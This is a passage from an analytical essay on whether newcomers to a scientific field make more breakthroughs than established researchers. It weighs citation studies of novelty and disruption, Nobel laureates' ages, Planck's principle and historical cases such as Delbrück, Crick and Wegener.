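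The data on age are the weakest part of this evidence, because Jones could find birth dates for only about 7.5% of American inventors, mainly people who had at some point patented independently. Each trend could also have other causes. Cheaper communication, for instance, would make teams larger even if there were no more to learn. As Jones argues, though, longer training and narrower expertise are hard to explain together unless there was more to learn. Otherwise, people who studied for longer should have become broader.

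Nobody in the model changes field, so its implications for newcomers have to be inferred. Someone who changes field has to go through much of the training again. Jones noticed that inventors who switched technologies tended to go longer between patents, which would make sense if they needed time to retrain. Joining a team reduces the problem, because a newcomer can contribute one part while colleagues supply the rest. There should also be less to learn in a young field, or after a scientific revolution has made much of the old knowledge unnecessary. Li and colleagues cite quantum physics in the 1920s as an example of a field where newcomers could reach the frontier quickly.

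Newcomers lack some knowledge that is hard to get from reading. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so people learn what has already been tried mostly through conversation. A beginner in a good laboratory can ask her supervisor whether an idea has been tried, but an outsider working alone may spend a year finding out. Choosing a good problem is also hard to learn from reading. Jones suggests that innovators with broader expertise choose better ideas because they can better judge how feasible and valuable those ideas are.

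A field can also be wrong about which approaches don't work. An approach that failed twenty years ago may work with faster computers or better instruments, and someone who doesn't know that it failed is more likely to try it. The field may also be wrong about which problems matter, and newcomers are supposed to question that assumption too. But people who don't know a field's mistaken beliefs usually don't know its correct ones either.

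### Recombining ideas or replacing them

According to the recombination theory, breakthroughs come from joining distant ideas, which favours people who have worked in more than one field. Li and colleagues propose a rival theory, that breakthroughs replace an existing idea within its own topic by serving the same purpose better. A researcher has to understand that purpose, and usually the weaknesses of the dominant idea, to produce such a replacement.

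They say Turing's 1936 paper displaced one by Kurt Gödel. Gödel had shown in 1931, using only symbols and axioms, that formal systems of logic have limits. Turing approached the problem by describing a machine that could carry out any calculation step by step. He was young and had little reputation to protect, but he knew the work he was replacing.

Li and his co-authors also compared the titles and abstracts of 136,831 highly cited papers with those of each paper's most cited reference. Novel papers tended to differ in topic from that reference. Among papers with positive disruption scores, the more disruptive ones were closer to it in topic. The most disruptive of these were about 29 percentile points more similar to it than the least disruptive, after adjusting for field, decade, team size and several other factors.

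This fits the replacement theory, but it may partly result from how the disruption index is calculated. A high score mostly means that later authors cite a paper instead of its most cited reference, which they can only do if the two papers serve a similar purpose. A paper can also replace another without being a breakthrough. As one example of a close match, Li's group gives a 1972 paper that improved a 1970 method for identifying chemicals in lichens. Its disruption score of 0.31 is in the top 1% of all papers, but it reads like a useful update.

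Patents provide better evidence that the two theories describe different kinds of success. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) studied patents on buckminsterfullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) and carbon nanotubes. They used software to detect topics from words that tend to occur together, then identified the patents that introduced each new topic. These patents tended to draw on a narrow range of earlier knowledge. Patents that drew on distant and varied knowledge received more citations, which Kaplan and Vakili treat as a sign of economic value. Less than 1% of the patents were breakthroughs in both novelty and economic value, but these seem to have had the most influence on later inventions.

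A wide mixture of knowledge may attract citations to an invention partly because, as Kaplan and Vakili point out, it can enlarge the invention's audience and make inventors and patent examiners more likely to find it. Their results come from a single area of technology and concern what a patent draws on, not who wrote it. Newcomers don't necessarily draw on a wider mixture than veterans, since a newcomer can study one topic intensively while a veteran ranges widely.

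Researchers who change fields may be able to disrupt their new field by bringing in methods from elsewhere. Li and his co-authors sorted tens of thousands of highly cited papers into theories and methods, and found that the methods were less novel but more disruptive on average (a disruption score of 0.032, against 0.013 for theories). Methods can often move between fields with little change, so a newcomer might replace a field's existing technique once she has learned enough to know what it is for.

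### A lower average and a wider spread

Newcomers could produce more of the very best work despite a lower average if the quality of their work varied more.

Let the quality of established researchers' work follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let newcomers' work have a mean of -0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The share of each group's work above a given level is then:

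| Quality above | Established researchers | Newcomers | Newcomers' share divided by established researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 12.4% | 0.8 |
| 1.67 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.36% | 2.6 |

The two groups have equal shares of work above a cutoff $x$ when $(x + 0.5)/1.3 = x$, which gives $x \approx 1.67$. Good work is more common among newcomers only if the cutoff for it is higher than that, and is rarer among them if the cutoff is lower. Newcomers' wider spread also gives them more very bad work, with about 12.4% of their work falling below -2, compared with 2.3% for established researchers.

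About 5% of all the work in this example lies above 1.65, however many people are in each group, and the two groups are almost equal at that level. A study that used the hit rate, with its usual cut-off at the top 5%, would therefore find almost no difference between newcomers and established researchers, while one that looked at the top one in a thousand would find newcomers well ahead.

But this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that newcomers' work has a greater spread in quality. If newcomers had the same lower mean but a standard deviation of 1, only 0.023% of their work would be above 3, about a sixth of the established researchers' share. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the two groups' shares would not become equal until a quality of 5, which about three in ten million pieces of established researchers' work would exceed. Real quality may not follow a bell curve either,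 and the shape of the curve matters most at the far ends.

The impact of newcomers' work may vary more than that of established researchers' work. Selection by employers and funders removes many of the weakest researchers before they become established, while newcomers include people who will soon leave. Newcomers may also attempt more unusual projects. Wang and co-authors found that highly novel papers were more likely to be among both the most cited and the least cited, though that finding is not specific to newcomers. On the other hand, supervisors often give beginners safe projects, which would make their impact vary less. Data on extreme outcomes are needed to determine whether newcomers' impact varies more overall.

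A wide spread in quality is more valuable if people can easily ignore bad work. *Recipes and Economic Growth* describes new ideas as combinations whose value is a random draw from a probability distribution. If ideas are like recipes, a bad one does little harm, because people can stop using it. Bad research usually does more harm, since reviewers have to read it and other people may build on it before they find the mistake.

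### Many newcomers with a small chance each

Newcomers' share of breakthroughs also depends on how many newcomers there are. In a field of 900 newcomers and 100 established researchers, let each newcomer have a 1% chance of making a breakthrough and each established researcher a 5% chance. The expected numbers are

$$900 \times 0.01 = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 \times 0.05 = 5$$

Each newcomer is one-fifth as likely as an established researcher to make a breakthrough. But newcomers are 90% of the field, so they still make 9 of the 14 breakthroughs, or 64%.

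A funder choosing between two otherwise similar applicants for one grant should pick the established researcher. But a field cannot create experienced researchers at will. If it already employs all 100 of them, admitting another 100 newcomers would add one expected breakthrough, provided they are as good as earlier recruits and don't take up too much of the established researchers' time.

### What each theory predicts

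The theories' predictions differ most clearly for researchers who change fields. If outside knowledge matters most, their papers should be more novel than those of researchers who stayed in the field. If the burden of knowledge matters most, their papers should have less impact the further the researchers move. Both could happen, so measuring only novelty or only impact isn't enough to tell which theory is right.

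| Theory | What studies should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Newcomers have no commitment to a field's assumptions | All kinds of newcomer write more disruptive papers than established researchers, and their advantage fades with experience in the field |
| Newcomers have less reputation to lose | Field-changers and outsiders with secure positions take more risks than beginners who still need a job |
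| Disagreement helps a group to learn | A field makes faster progress after an influx of newcomers, even if their own papers are no better than other people's |
| Newcomers recombine knowledge from elsewhere | Field-changers write more novel papers but beginners do not, and field-changers do best in teams with established researchers |
| The burden of knowledge holds newcomers back | A field-changer's impact falls as pivot size grows, but falls less in young fields and in teams with established researchers |
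| Newcomers repeat failures and choose the wrong problems | Outsiders working alone do worse than beginners who have experienced supervisors |
| Breakthroughs replace an idea within its own topic | The most disruptive papers come from people who know the topic well, whatever their age, and field-changers' papers are novel but not disruptive |
| Newcomers' work varies more in quality | Newcomers have more than their share of both the best and the worst papers, and their share of the best grows as the threshold rises |
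| Newcomers are simply numerous | Newcomers' share of breakthroughs is no larger than their share of the field's researchers |

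## Historical cases and the ages of prizewinning scientists

Before large citation databases existed, sociologists looked for newcomers among the founders of new sciences. In 1960 Joseph Ben-David argued that medicine's most radical innovations had come from people at its margins. Louis Pasteur, who helped found bacteriology, was a chemist with no medical degree, and Robert Koch was a country doctor when he published his work on anthrax in 1876. Sigmund Freud developed psychoanalysis while treating private patients. Ben-David thought that people who combined scientific training with practical work met problems that academic researchers could ignore, and had the means to turn them into research.

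Ben-David and Randall Collins extended the argument in 1966 to explain why experimental psychology took root in Germany when similar ideas were available elsewhere. They attributed this mostly to the academic job market, since physiology had high standing but few vacant professorships, while philosophy had more openings. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and worked in physiology, took a chair in philosophy in 1874 and opened a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879. He applied the experimental methods of physiology to philosophical questions, which let him keep some of his old field's prestige. Gustav Fechner had measured sensations experimentally some twenty years earlier, but he did not train a school of successors.

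This thesis supports the case for newcomers who are already experienced researchers in another field. Wundt changed fields in his forties, after two decades of research, and Pasteur was in his fifties when he turned to human disease, so their cases offer little support for beginners. Founding a discipline also takes posts, students and a laboratory, so the founder of a science need not have had its best ideas. Ben-David and Collins also started from sciences that had succeeded, which left out any marginal people whose new sciences never caught on.

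### The test in X-ray astronomy

In 1983 Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh tested the marginality thesis on X-ray astronomy, a field with a clear beginning. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays from space, so detecting them takes rockets or satellites, which most astronomers had no experience with. In 1962 a team led by Riccardo Giacconi, who had trained in cosmic-ray physics, launched a rocket that found the first known X-ray source outside the solar system, and other physicists followed him into the field.

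Gieryn and Hirsh compared the field's innovators with other scientists who worked in it, instead of starting from a list of famous outsiders. They measured marginality in more than one way and concluded that innovators were not consistently marginal. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton objected in 1984 that they had dismissed the effect too readily, and Gieryn and Hirsh published a reply.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which group a scientist is marginal to. Giacconi was an outsider to astronomy but one of the most central figures in X-ray astronomy. A physicist who joined his team in 1965 would also have come from outside astronomy, but would have joined a group of physicists already doing the work. Whether the innovators count as marginal can therefore depend on whether one compares them with astronomers in general or with their own colleagues.

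Joining a new field early also does not necessarily mean contributing much to it. In *The aging of a science and its exploitation of innovation*, Gieryn (1981) studied X-ray and radio astronomers of different ages, but noted that someone still needed to analyse citations to their papers to judge how useful the younger and older astronomers' contributions were.

### Physicists in molecular biology

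The physicists who moved into biology between the 1930s and the 1950s are probably the best-known examples in modern science of researchers changing fields. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, became interested in biology after hearing a lecture by Niels Bohr in 1932. He began by writing a paper on the nature of genes with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer. After moving to California in 1937, he learned to work with bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, from Emory Ellis, who was already studying them there.

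Delbrück's most famous experiment, published in 1943, shows what a physicist could add. Some bacteria survive a virus that kills their neighbours. Either contact with the virus makes a few cells resistant, or a few had mutated before it arrived. To find out which, Delbrück and Salvador Luria, a microbiologist who had trained as a physician, grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors.

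If contact caused the resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of surviving, and the variance of the counts would be about equal to their mean. If mutations instead arose before the exposure, a cell that mutated ten generations earlier would leave $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ resistant descendants. A few cultures with early mutations would then have very many survivors, while most would have hardly any, so the variance would be far larger than the mean. Luria and Delbrück found this larger variance. Luria had thought of the experiment, and Delbrück supplied much of the mathematics.

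Delbrück also brought the hope that the study of genes would run into a paradox that ordinary physics could not resolve, as the study of atoms had, and so reveal new laws. Molecular biologists found no such paradox and explained heredity with ordinary chemistry.

Popular accounts often use Francis Crick as an example of a successful newcomer. According to *The genius of the amateur*, a Works in Progress essay in praise of outsiders, Crick succeeded by importing ideas from physics rather than by mastering biochemical techniques better than his contemporaries. There is some truth in this, as he had helped to work out mathematically how a helix scatters X-rays, which made it easier to interpret the X-ray pictures of DNA taken at King's College London.

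But Crick had been learning biology for about six years by 1953, and James Watson was a biologist who had trained under Luria. Their worst mistakes with DNA came from gaps in their knowledge of chemistry. Their first model, in 1951, had three strands with the phosphate groups on the inside. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, saw at once that it held far too little water. In 1953 Watson was trying to pair the bases using the wrong chemical forms, which he had taken from textbooks, until Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, corrected him. With the right forms, the bases fitted together. The discovery needed a physicist, but it also needed Franklin's measurements and nearby colleagues who knew more chemistry than Crick did.

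Works in Progress also lists Venki Ramakrishnan, who left physics for biology and shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He began again as a graduate student in biology in 1976, at 24, straight after his doctorate in physics, not in his thirties as the essay states. He joined a group working on ribosomes two years later and had studied them for about two decades when he published his prizewinning structure in 2000. His training in physics may well have helped him, but he was an established researcher by then, so his career is poor evidence that being new to a field helps.

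These cases fit the theory that field-changers do best by combining their old knowledge with that of colleagues in the new field, but they can't show how often this works. George Gamow, another physicist, proposed in 1954 that proteins form directly in diamond-shaped gaps along the DNA molecule. He was wrong, but he got biologists thinking about DNA as a code. Historians remember Gamow because he was already famous. Physicists who entered biology and produced little are far harder to find, and without counting them we can't compare the success rate of physicists who made the move with that of biologists.

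### Planck's principle

Max Planck, whose work in 1900 began quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. The economist Paul Samuelson shortened this to say that science progresses one funeral at a time. Charles Darwin had similarly hoped, in *On the Origin of Species*, that young naturalists would judge his theory fairly.

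The principle is about who accepts new ideas, so even if older scientists do resist new theories, it doesn't follow that younger ones invent them. Darwin was 50 and a respected naturalist when he published the *Origin* in 1859. Planck was 42 when he introduced the quantum (Edge, *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?*, 2014), and he had worked on heat for most of his career.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in 1978 by tracing when British scientists accepted evolution. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it by then. Among those who had accepted it, age in 1859 did not predict how quickly they did so. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study of 78 scientists' written opinions from 1859 to 1869 that also found no influence of age.

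In geology, the early adopters of the idea that continents move were older scientists. Peter Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s, when their field accepted the idea. Those who adopted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the gap was twenty-three years. The gap began to close in 1966, as strong evidence arrived from the ocean floor, and younger scientists then became more likely than older ones to adopt the idea.

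Messeri's explanation is that supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and senior scientists are better able to take that risk. Once the theory is respectable, the risk is small, and younger scientists adopt it faster because they are less committed to the old view. This gives some support to the idea that security makes people bolder, but the evidence comes from a single controversy in which the new theory turned out to be right, so the data don't include older scientists who backed theories that failed.

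The people who developed the theory also varied in age and seniority. Harry Hess, who proposed in 1962 that the sea floor spreads, was a Princeton professor in his fifties. Fred Vine, who used magnetic stripes in the ocean crust to support the idea a year later, was a doctoral student in his twenties working with his supervisor, Drummond Matthews.

Much larger studies of recent science offer stronger evidence that young researchers are more open to new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to do so. In biomedicine the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory, so this pair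 is often a student and a supervisor, much like Vine and Matthews. However, Planck had in mind scientists accepting that their own theories are wrong, which is harder than trying out a recent idea.

His principle also differs from the claim that leading scientists keep newcomers out while they are alive. Economists have tested that claim by following fields after a leading scientist dies.

### The ages of Nobel laureates

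The ages of prizewinners offer a more systematic record than individual careers. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, used biographies and other historical sources to date the work behind the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1900 to 2008. Their 525 laureates had been getting older:

| Field | Mean age, work done by 1905 | Mean age, work done from 1985 | Rise in years |
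|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

The later period has few laureates, so each of those averages could be off by five or six years, but the rise is statistically significant in every field. Around 1900, about a fifth of prizewinning work came from people under 30, but by the end of the century almost none did. Jones and Weinberg report that changes in the population's age structure do not explain the decline in early achievement.

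The rise in age supports Jones's theory that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Averages for the whole century hide this rise. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, a separate collection, gives mean ages of 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine, but in Jones and Weinberg's figures, physics had the oldest laureates of the three by the end of the century.

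Physics once had very young prizewinners. According to Jones and Weinberg's fitted curves, the share of prizewinning work in physics done by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share done by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. By 2000, the share done by age 40 had fallen to 19%. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable surge. Historians usually date the creation of quantum mechanics to between 1900 and 1927. The peak for work done by age 40 came a little later, but its date is uncertain by about ten years in either direction.

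A new theory can favour the young by making old knowledge less useful. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism. At 23 he produced the first complete version of quantum mechanics. An older physicist would have known far more classical theory, but it helped little with the new problems, and everyone had to learn the new methods from scratch.

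Jones and Weinberg examined the reference lists of the 100 most cited papers in each field each year to see how much they drew on older work. If top papers cite mostly recent work, a researcher presumably needs to know less of the older literature. Physics' reliance on recent work, relative to other sciences, peaked in 1935, close to the peak in youthful achievement. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that older physicists therefore seem to have had no advantage from knowing more about the field.

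Jones and Weinberg compared each physicist's papers only with that same physicist's other papers, and found that individuals also turned towards recent work, with a peak in 1920. The arrival of many young physicists who cited what they had read therefore does not fully explain this pattern.

Quantum physics was also unusually theoretical. The share of prizewinning physics with an important theoretical part peaked at 46% in 1933, and theorists tend to do their best work earlier. Across all three fields, Jones and Weinberg estimate that

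$$\text{age at prizewinning work} = 31.9 + 0.304 \times \text{age at doctorate} - 4.4 \times \text{theory}$$

where theory is 1 for theoretical work and 0 otherwise. The formula gives an average age of about 35 for a theorist with a doctorate at 25, and about 41 for an experimenter with a doctorate at 30. That is a difference of six years, less than half the rise in physics over the century, so longer training and the retreat from theory do not account for all of it. Jones and Weinberg also found the surge of youth among theorists and experimenters separately. They do not claim to have identified the causes.

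Laureates' ages when they did their prizewinning work probably understate somewhat how old scientists are when they make great discoveries. Laureates in the second dataset waited about 17 years on average between the work and the award, and the Nobel committees do not normally honour the dead, so someone who makes a great discovery at 70 is less likely to live long enough to receive the prize.

### Youth is not the same as newness

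Heisenberg was young but not new to physics. By 1925 he had studied under Arnold Sommerfeld, worked with Max Born and Niels Bohr, and published several papers on atomic structure. Crick, who was 36 when he and Watson found the structure of DNA, had changed fields. Both count as young in a table of laureates' ages, so the table can't show whether being new to the field contributed to their success.

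Antoine Lavoisier distinguished between being young and being new to a field. In the 1780s, while chemists were resisting his account of combustion, he hoped that the young would be more receptive, and also that mathematicians and physicists who were new to chemistry would be.

The philosopher K. Brad Wray has challenged the part of Kuhn's claim about youth. *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent* reports that middle-aged scientists made more than their share of the significant discoveries in the first 22 years of bacteriology. Wray also sets out the usual reasons for favouring the young, such as their greater energy, freedom from administrative work and supposed creativity. Bacteriology is a useful case because almost everyone in so new a field was a newcomer, so differences between its younger and older members are unlikely to come from how long they had been in the field.

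Wray argues that scientists must become central to a research community before they can get the equipment, money and contacts that important discoveries require. Being new to a field would then be a handicap even where being young is not. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2024), a study of how ideas spread, is consistent with this. It found that young innovators' ideas spread best among people close to them in the network of researchers, many of whom were young and open to new ideas. Further away, mid-career innovators' ideas did better because those innovators were better connected. Overall, mid-career scientists' ideas were the most widely adopted. That may reflect their contacts as much as the quality of their ideas, so adoption rates are an imperfect measure of who does the most original work.

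### Lists of successful outsiders

A Works in Progress essay opens with three outsiders who succeeded: a draper who was the first to observe bacteria, a clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, and a musician who discovered Uranus. To find out whether outsiders succeed more often than insiders, one would also need to know how many drapers looked through microscopes and saw nothing of interest, and how many people proposed methods of finding longitude that didn't work.

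A definition of "outsider" can also be wide enough to include most successful people. Works in Progress includes anyone from another discipline, anyone outside the established institutions, and anyone too early in their career to belong to the senior establishment. It therefore counts Heisenberg, as well as Albert Einstein, who was a patent examiner in 1905. Einstein worked outside the universities, but he was not a beginner and had not changed fields. He had a diploma in physics and had been publishing in a leading physics journal since 1901.

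In the essay's own count of roughly 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, 18 had prize citations that explicitly connected artificial intelligence with brain science, and 14 of those 18 had at least partly interdisciplinary training. But people who win prizes for connecting two fields are likely to have trained in both. A fairer comparison would start with everyone who tried to connect the two fields.

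Examples chosen for their success may also show a different kind of success from the one in question. A reader wrote to Works in Progress to object that the draper and the clockmaker had made observations and tools, not new theories. One of the essay's authors replied that he had meant "paradigm shift" to include tools as well as theories. The examples fit that broader meaning, but then they are not evidence about Kuhn's claim, which used the term more narrowly.

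Alfred Wegener comes closer to what Kuhn meant. He was a meteorologist with no formal background in geology when he proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved. He was right, although some geologists dismissed the matching coastlines as coincidence. But his critics were right that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent, and the theory won general acceptance only after earth scientists had found a better mechanism and spent years collecting evidence from the sea floor. Works in Progress counts him as a success for outsiders, though he would have been judged a failure when he died in 1930.

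Lord Kelvin, a physicist, seldom appears on such lists as an outsider, though he was one in geology. In 1862 he calculated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was between 20 million and 400 million years old, and he later favoured the lower end of that range. Geologists and Darwin's supporters thought their theories required much more time, and they were right, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Like Delbrück and Crick, Kelvin brought mathematics and a fresh approach from another field, but he made a mistaken assumption about the Earth's interior.

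## Large-scale comparisons of beginners and senior researchers

Citation databases include many of the unsuccessful newcomers who are missing from lists of famous outsiders. Two recent studies used such databases to compare beginners with senior researchers across all of science. Both found that less experienced authors write more disruptive papers, but their results on novelty conflict. One found that teams with more beginners write more novel papers, while the other found that novelty rises with experience.

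### Teams with more beginners

Kamal and Baten analysed 29,054,261 articles published between 1941 and 2020 in 19 broad disciplines. For each article, they calculated the share of authors who were beginners, meaning people with no publications before the year the article was published. They compared this share with the article's disruption percentile, its rank among all the articles by disruption index.

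The correlation between a paper's share of beginners and its disruption was 0.11. The square of that figure is about 0.01, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in disruption. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares papers in pairs, was 0.063. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of papers, the one with the larger share of beginners is also the more disruptive about 53% of the time.

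Kamal and Baten also report rank correlations of 1.0, but these don't measure the size of the effect. They grouped papers with the same number of authors by how many beginners each paper had, then compared the groups' average disruption. A rank correlation of 1.0 means only that the average rises with each additional beginner. Teams of three, for example, form four groups, with zero, one, two or three beginners. The correlation would be 1.0 whether the groups' average percentiles were 50, 51, 52 and 53 or 20, 40, 60 and 80. People writing alone form only two groups, so any two different averages give either 1 or -1.

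The pattern is weak but appears in every decade and every discipline. The correlation ranges from 0.075 in history to 0.142 in environmental science, and it rose from 0.04 in the 1940s to 0.14 in the 2010s. However, 45% of the papers are from the 2010s, and those have had the least time to collect citations. An association this weak might still interest a funder who supports thousands of projects, but it is little help in predicting how any particular team will do.

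Disruption was highest when every author was a beginner. When beginners had non-beginner coauthors, their papers were more disruptive if those coauthors were early in their careers rather than senior, and also if the coauthors had previously written disruptive papers. Kamal and Baten also ranked 103 common team compositions, and beginners outnumbered everyone else in 15 of the 50 most disruptive. This count is hard to interpret without the corresponding count for the other 53.

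Beginners' teams also combined sources in more unusual ways. Kamal and Baten measured this with the median $z$ score of each paper's pairs of cited journals, where a lower score means a more unusual paper. They compared papers on which at most a quarter of the authors were beginners with papers on which at least three-quarters were. The share of papers scoring below a given value differed between the two groups by up to 14 percentage points, which is noticeable, though the groups still overlap heavily.

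Papers with a larger share of beginners tended to have less impact, measured by citations after ten years. Kamal and Baten conclude that the most disruptive papers are an exception, and that beginner-heavy teams' work in this group is highly cited. Their evidence is that, among these papers, citations rose consistently with disruptiveness only for the teams with the most beginners.

This exception is a correlation within each group, so it doesn't show that beginners' very disruptive papers are cited more than senior researchers'. Suppose three such papers by beginners have 4, 6 and 8 citations, in order of increasing disruption, while three by senior researchers have 30, 20 and 25. Only the beginners' citations rise with disruption, but the senior researchers' papers are cited far more. Some of the correlation also comes from how the disruption score is calculated. If most of the papers citing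 a work don't cite its references, more citations of the same kind raise its score.

### Disruption and novelty over a career

In *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (*Science*, May 2026), Cui, Lin and colleagues found that disruption falls with academic age while novelty rises. Their sample was 12.5 million people who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to the University of Chicago announcement *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026).

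Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of writing a paper in the top 10% for disruption fell sharply with age in every field. Since all of them stayed in science, this decline cannot be explained by more disruptive scientists leaving.

Lingfei Wu, a co-author of the study, told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that older scientists recombine ideas more because "as you age, you know more things". This explanation fits the recombination theory.

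Scientists also cite older work as their careers progress, with the average age of their references rising by about one month per year. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the study, followed 1.1 million people who had published for at least twenty years. Their average reference was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve after forty years. Mathematicians cited the oldest work, averaging nearly thirteen years old, and computer scientists the most recent, at about seven. References have been getting older throughout science, but those of individual scientists aged faster than the average.

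An increase of one month a year is small. If a scientist kept citing the same papers, her references would age by twelve months a year. An increase of only one month means that citing newer work offsets the other eleven. If her references are ten years old on average, replacing about a tenth of them with recent papers each year would do this. James Evans, another of the study's authors, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas", a much stronger claim than this result supports.

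The study has other evidence of attachment to the past. Pittwire reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically came out about two years before the scientist's own first paper. Some of this would happen without any nostalgia, because a scientist has more time to cite a paper from the start of her career than one from her twentieth year. The 2022 version also found that the share of papers making at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career. However, it counted any citation that compared or contrasted two works as critical, and such comparisons need not be hostile.

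Papers with a single author are a useful check because no co-authors' ages can affect the result. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), a study of gender and unusual research, included academic age among the factors it adjusted for. In solo papers, each additional year of academic age was associated with a disruption score 0.00003 to 0.00004 higher. Over forty years that adds up to less than 0.002, while a paper needs a score of about 0.02 to reach the top 5%, so age made practically no difference to the average score. This straight-line estimate could miss a drop just after the first paper, and it describes average papers, whereas Cui's group looked at the most disruptive ones. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that ageing makes everyone's work less disruptive.

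### Are beginners more novel?

The two large studies agree on disruption but give opposite answers on novelty. They differ in several ways that could account for this.

| | Kamal and Baten | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People included | Nearly all authors, including those who published only once | Scientists with at least three papers |
| Comparison | Teams with more beginners against teams with fewer | Scientists at different points in their careers |
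| Novelty score | Median score of the paper's pairs of cited journals | How far the paper draws on previously unconnected domains |
| Disruption | Higher in teams with more beginners | Falls with academic age |
| Novelty | Higher in teams with more beginners | Rises with academic age |

People who publish once or twice and then stop may matter most. They include students who leave research, doctors who write up an unusual case and engineers who report on a project. Cui's group left them out, but they probably make up a large share of the beginners in Kamal and Baten's data.

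Both results could be right. Suppose that half of all beginners publish once and leave, and that their papers average 70 on a 100-point scale of novelty. The other half start at 45 and rise to 55 by the time they are senior. Beginners would then average 57.5 and senior researchers 55, so a comparison of the two groups would find that beginners' work is more novel. But the work of everyone who stayed became more novel with age, and a study of people with longer careers would find only that increase.

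The disagreement could also come from how the studies score novelty. The median can miss a few unusual sources in a conventional reference list, so Uzzi and co-authors also looked at the tail. If older scientists mostly add a few unusual sources to a conventional list, a score sensitive to those sources will rise with age, but the median may not.

Neither explanation is fully satisfying. Kamal and Baten found that beginners' papers were more novel with early-career co-authors than with senior ones. These early-career co-authors had all published before, so people who publish only once cannot be the whole explanation. It is also odd that Kamal and Baten's beginners score higher on both novelty and disruption, because Li and co-authors found that more novel papers are generally less disruptive, and Cui's results follow that pattern.

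Researchers could settle much of this by calculating both novelty scores for the same papers, first with every author and then with only those who published at least three times. For now, the claim that beginners' work is more disruptive has better support than the claim that it is more novel.

### The dispute over the disruption index

The study in *Science* received wide press coverage, and within weeks two sociologists of science had written a rebuttal, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026). They argue that the index detects changes in whom people cite, which can happen for many reasons unrelated to new ideas.

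They point out that a paper can get a positive score with only three citations. If two of the three citing papers ignore its references, one does not, and nobody else cites those references, then

$$D = \frac{2-1}{3} = 0.33$$

Nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough on this evidence, yet its score would be far above the threshold for the top 5%.

Cui's group had also concluded that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work. Larrègue and Gingras used the same data to label the countries that the published chart had left unnamed. The most disruptive were Iraq, where 57.5% of articles had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56%. India came 26th with 34.3%, and China 66th with 26.9%.

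Age cannot explain these differences. The average academic age was 5.2 years in Iraq, 5.5 in Nigeria and 5.4 in China, yet Iraq's share of disruptive articles was twice China's. The ten most disruptive countries averaged 1,836 publications, compared with 27,196 for the ten least disruptive. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems have different citing habits, or cite local work instead of internationally known papers.

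This is strong evidence against using the index to compare countries. Larrègue and Gingras also reject it as a measure of innovation altogether, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A scientist's country and language usually stay the same throughout her career, so differences between countries are less of a problem when comparing her early and later papers. The index also did reasonably well at separating papers that scientists had named as disruptive from papers they had named as developmental.

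The problem is more serious for Kamal and Baten, who compared teams from around the world. They report separate results for each team size, decade and discipline, but not for each country. A country whose research system is growing quickly will have many beginners. If local citing habits also raise its papers' disruption scores, beginners will seem more disruptive even if they are no different from senior researchers in the same country.

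Larrègue and Gingras also criticise the study's analysis of retirement. Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. Cui and his co-authors compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after this rule ended, and concluded that the change caused American scientists to cite older work. The estimated difference was about 0.3 years, and it was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999.

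A delay of a few years is plausible, because the number of professors over 70 would have grown gradually. The more serious problem is that the two countries had begun to diverge around 1989, before the rule changed. Using another database, Web of Science, Larrègue and Gingras found almost no difference between the countries from 1995 to 2024, with an average reference age of 10.0 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. The analysis also measures only the age of references, and American scientists could have started citing slightly older papers without their work becoming less innovative.

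### A re-analysis with other measures

James Evans himself now doubts what the index shows about age. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) divides citations into three types by what else the citing paper cites.

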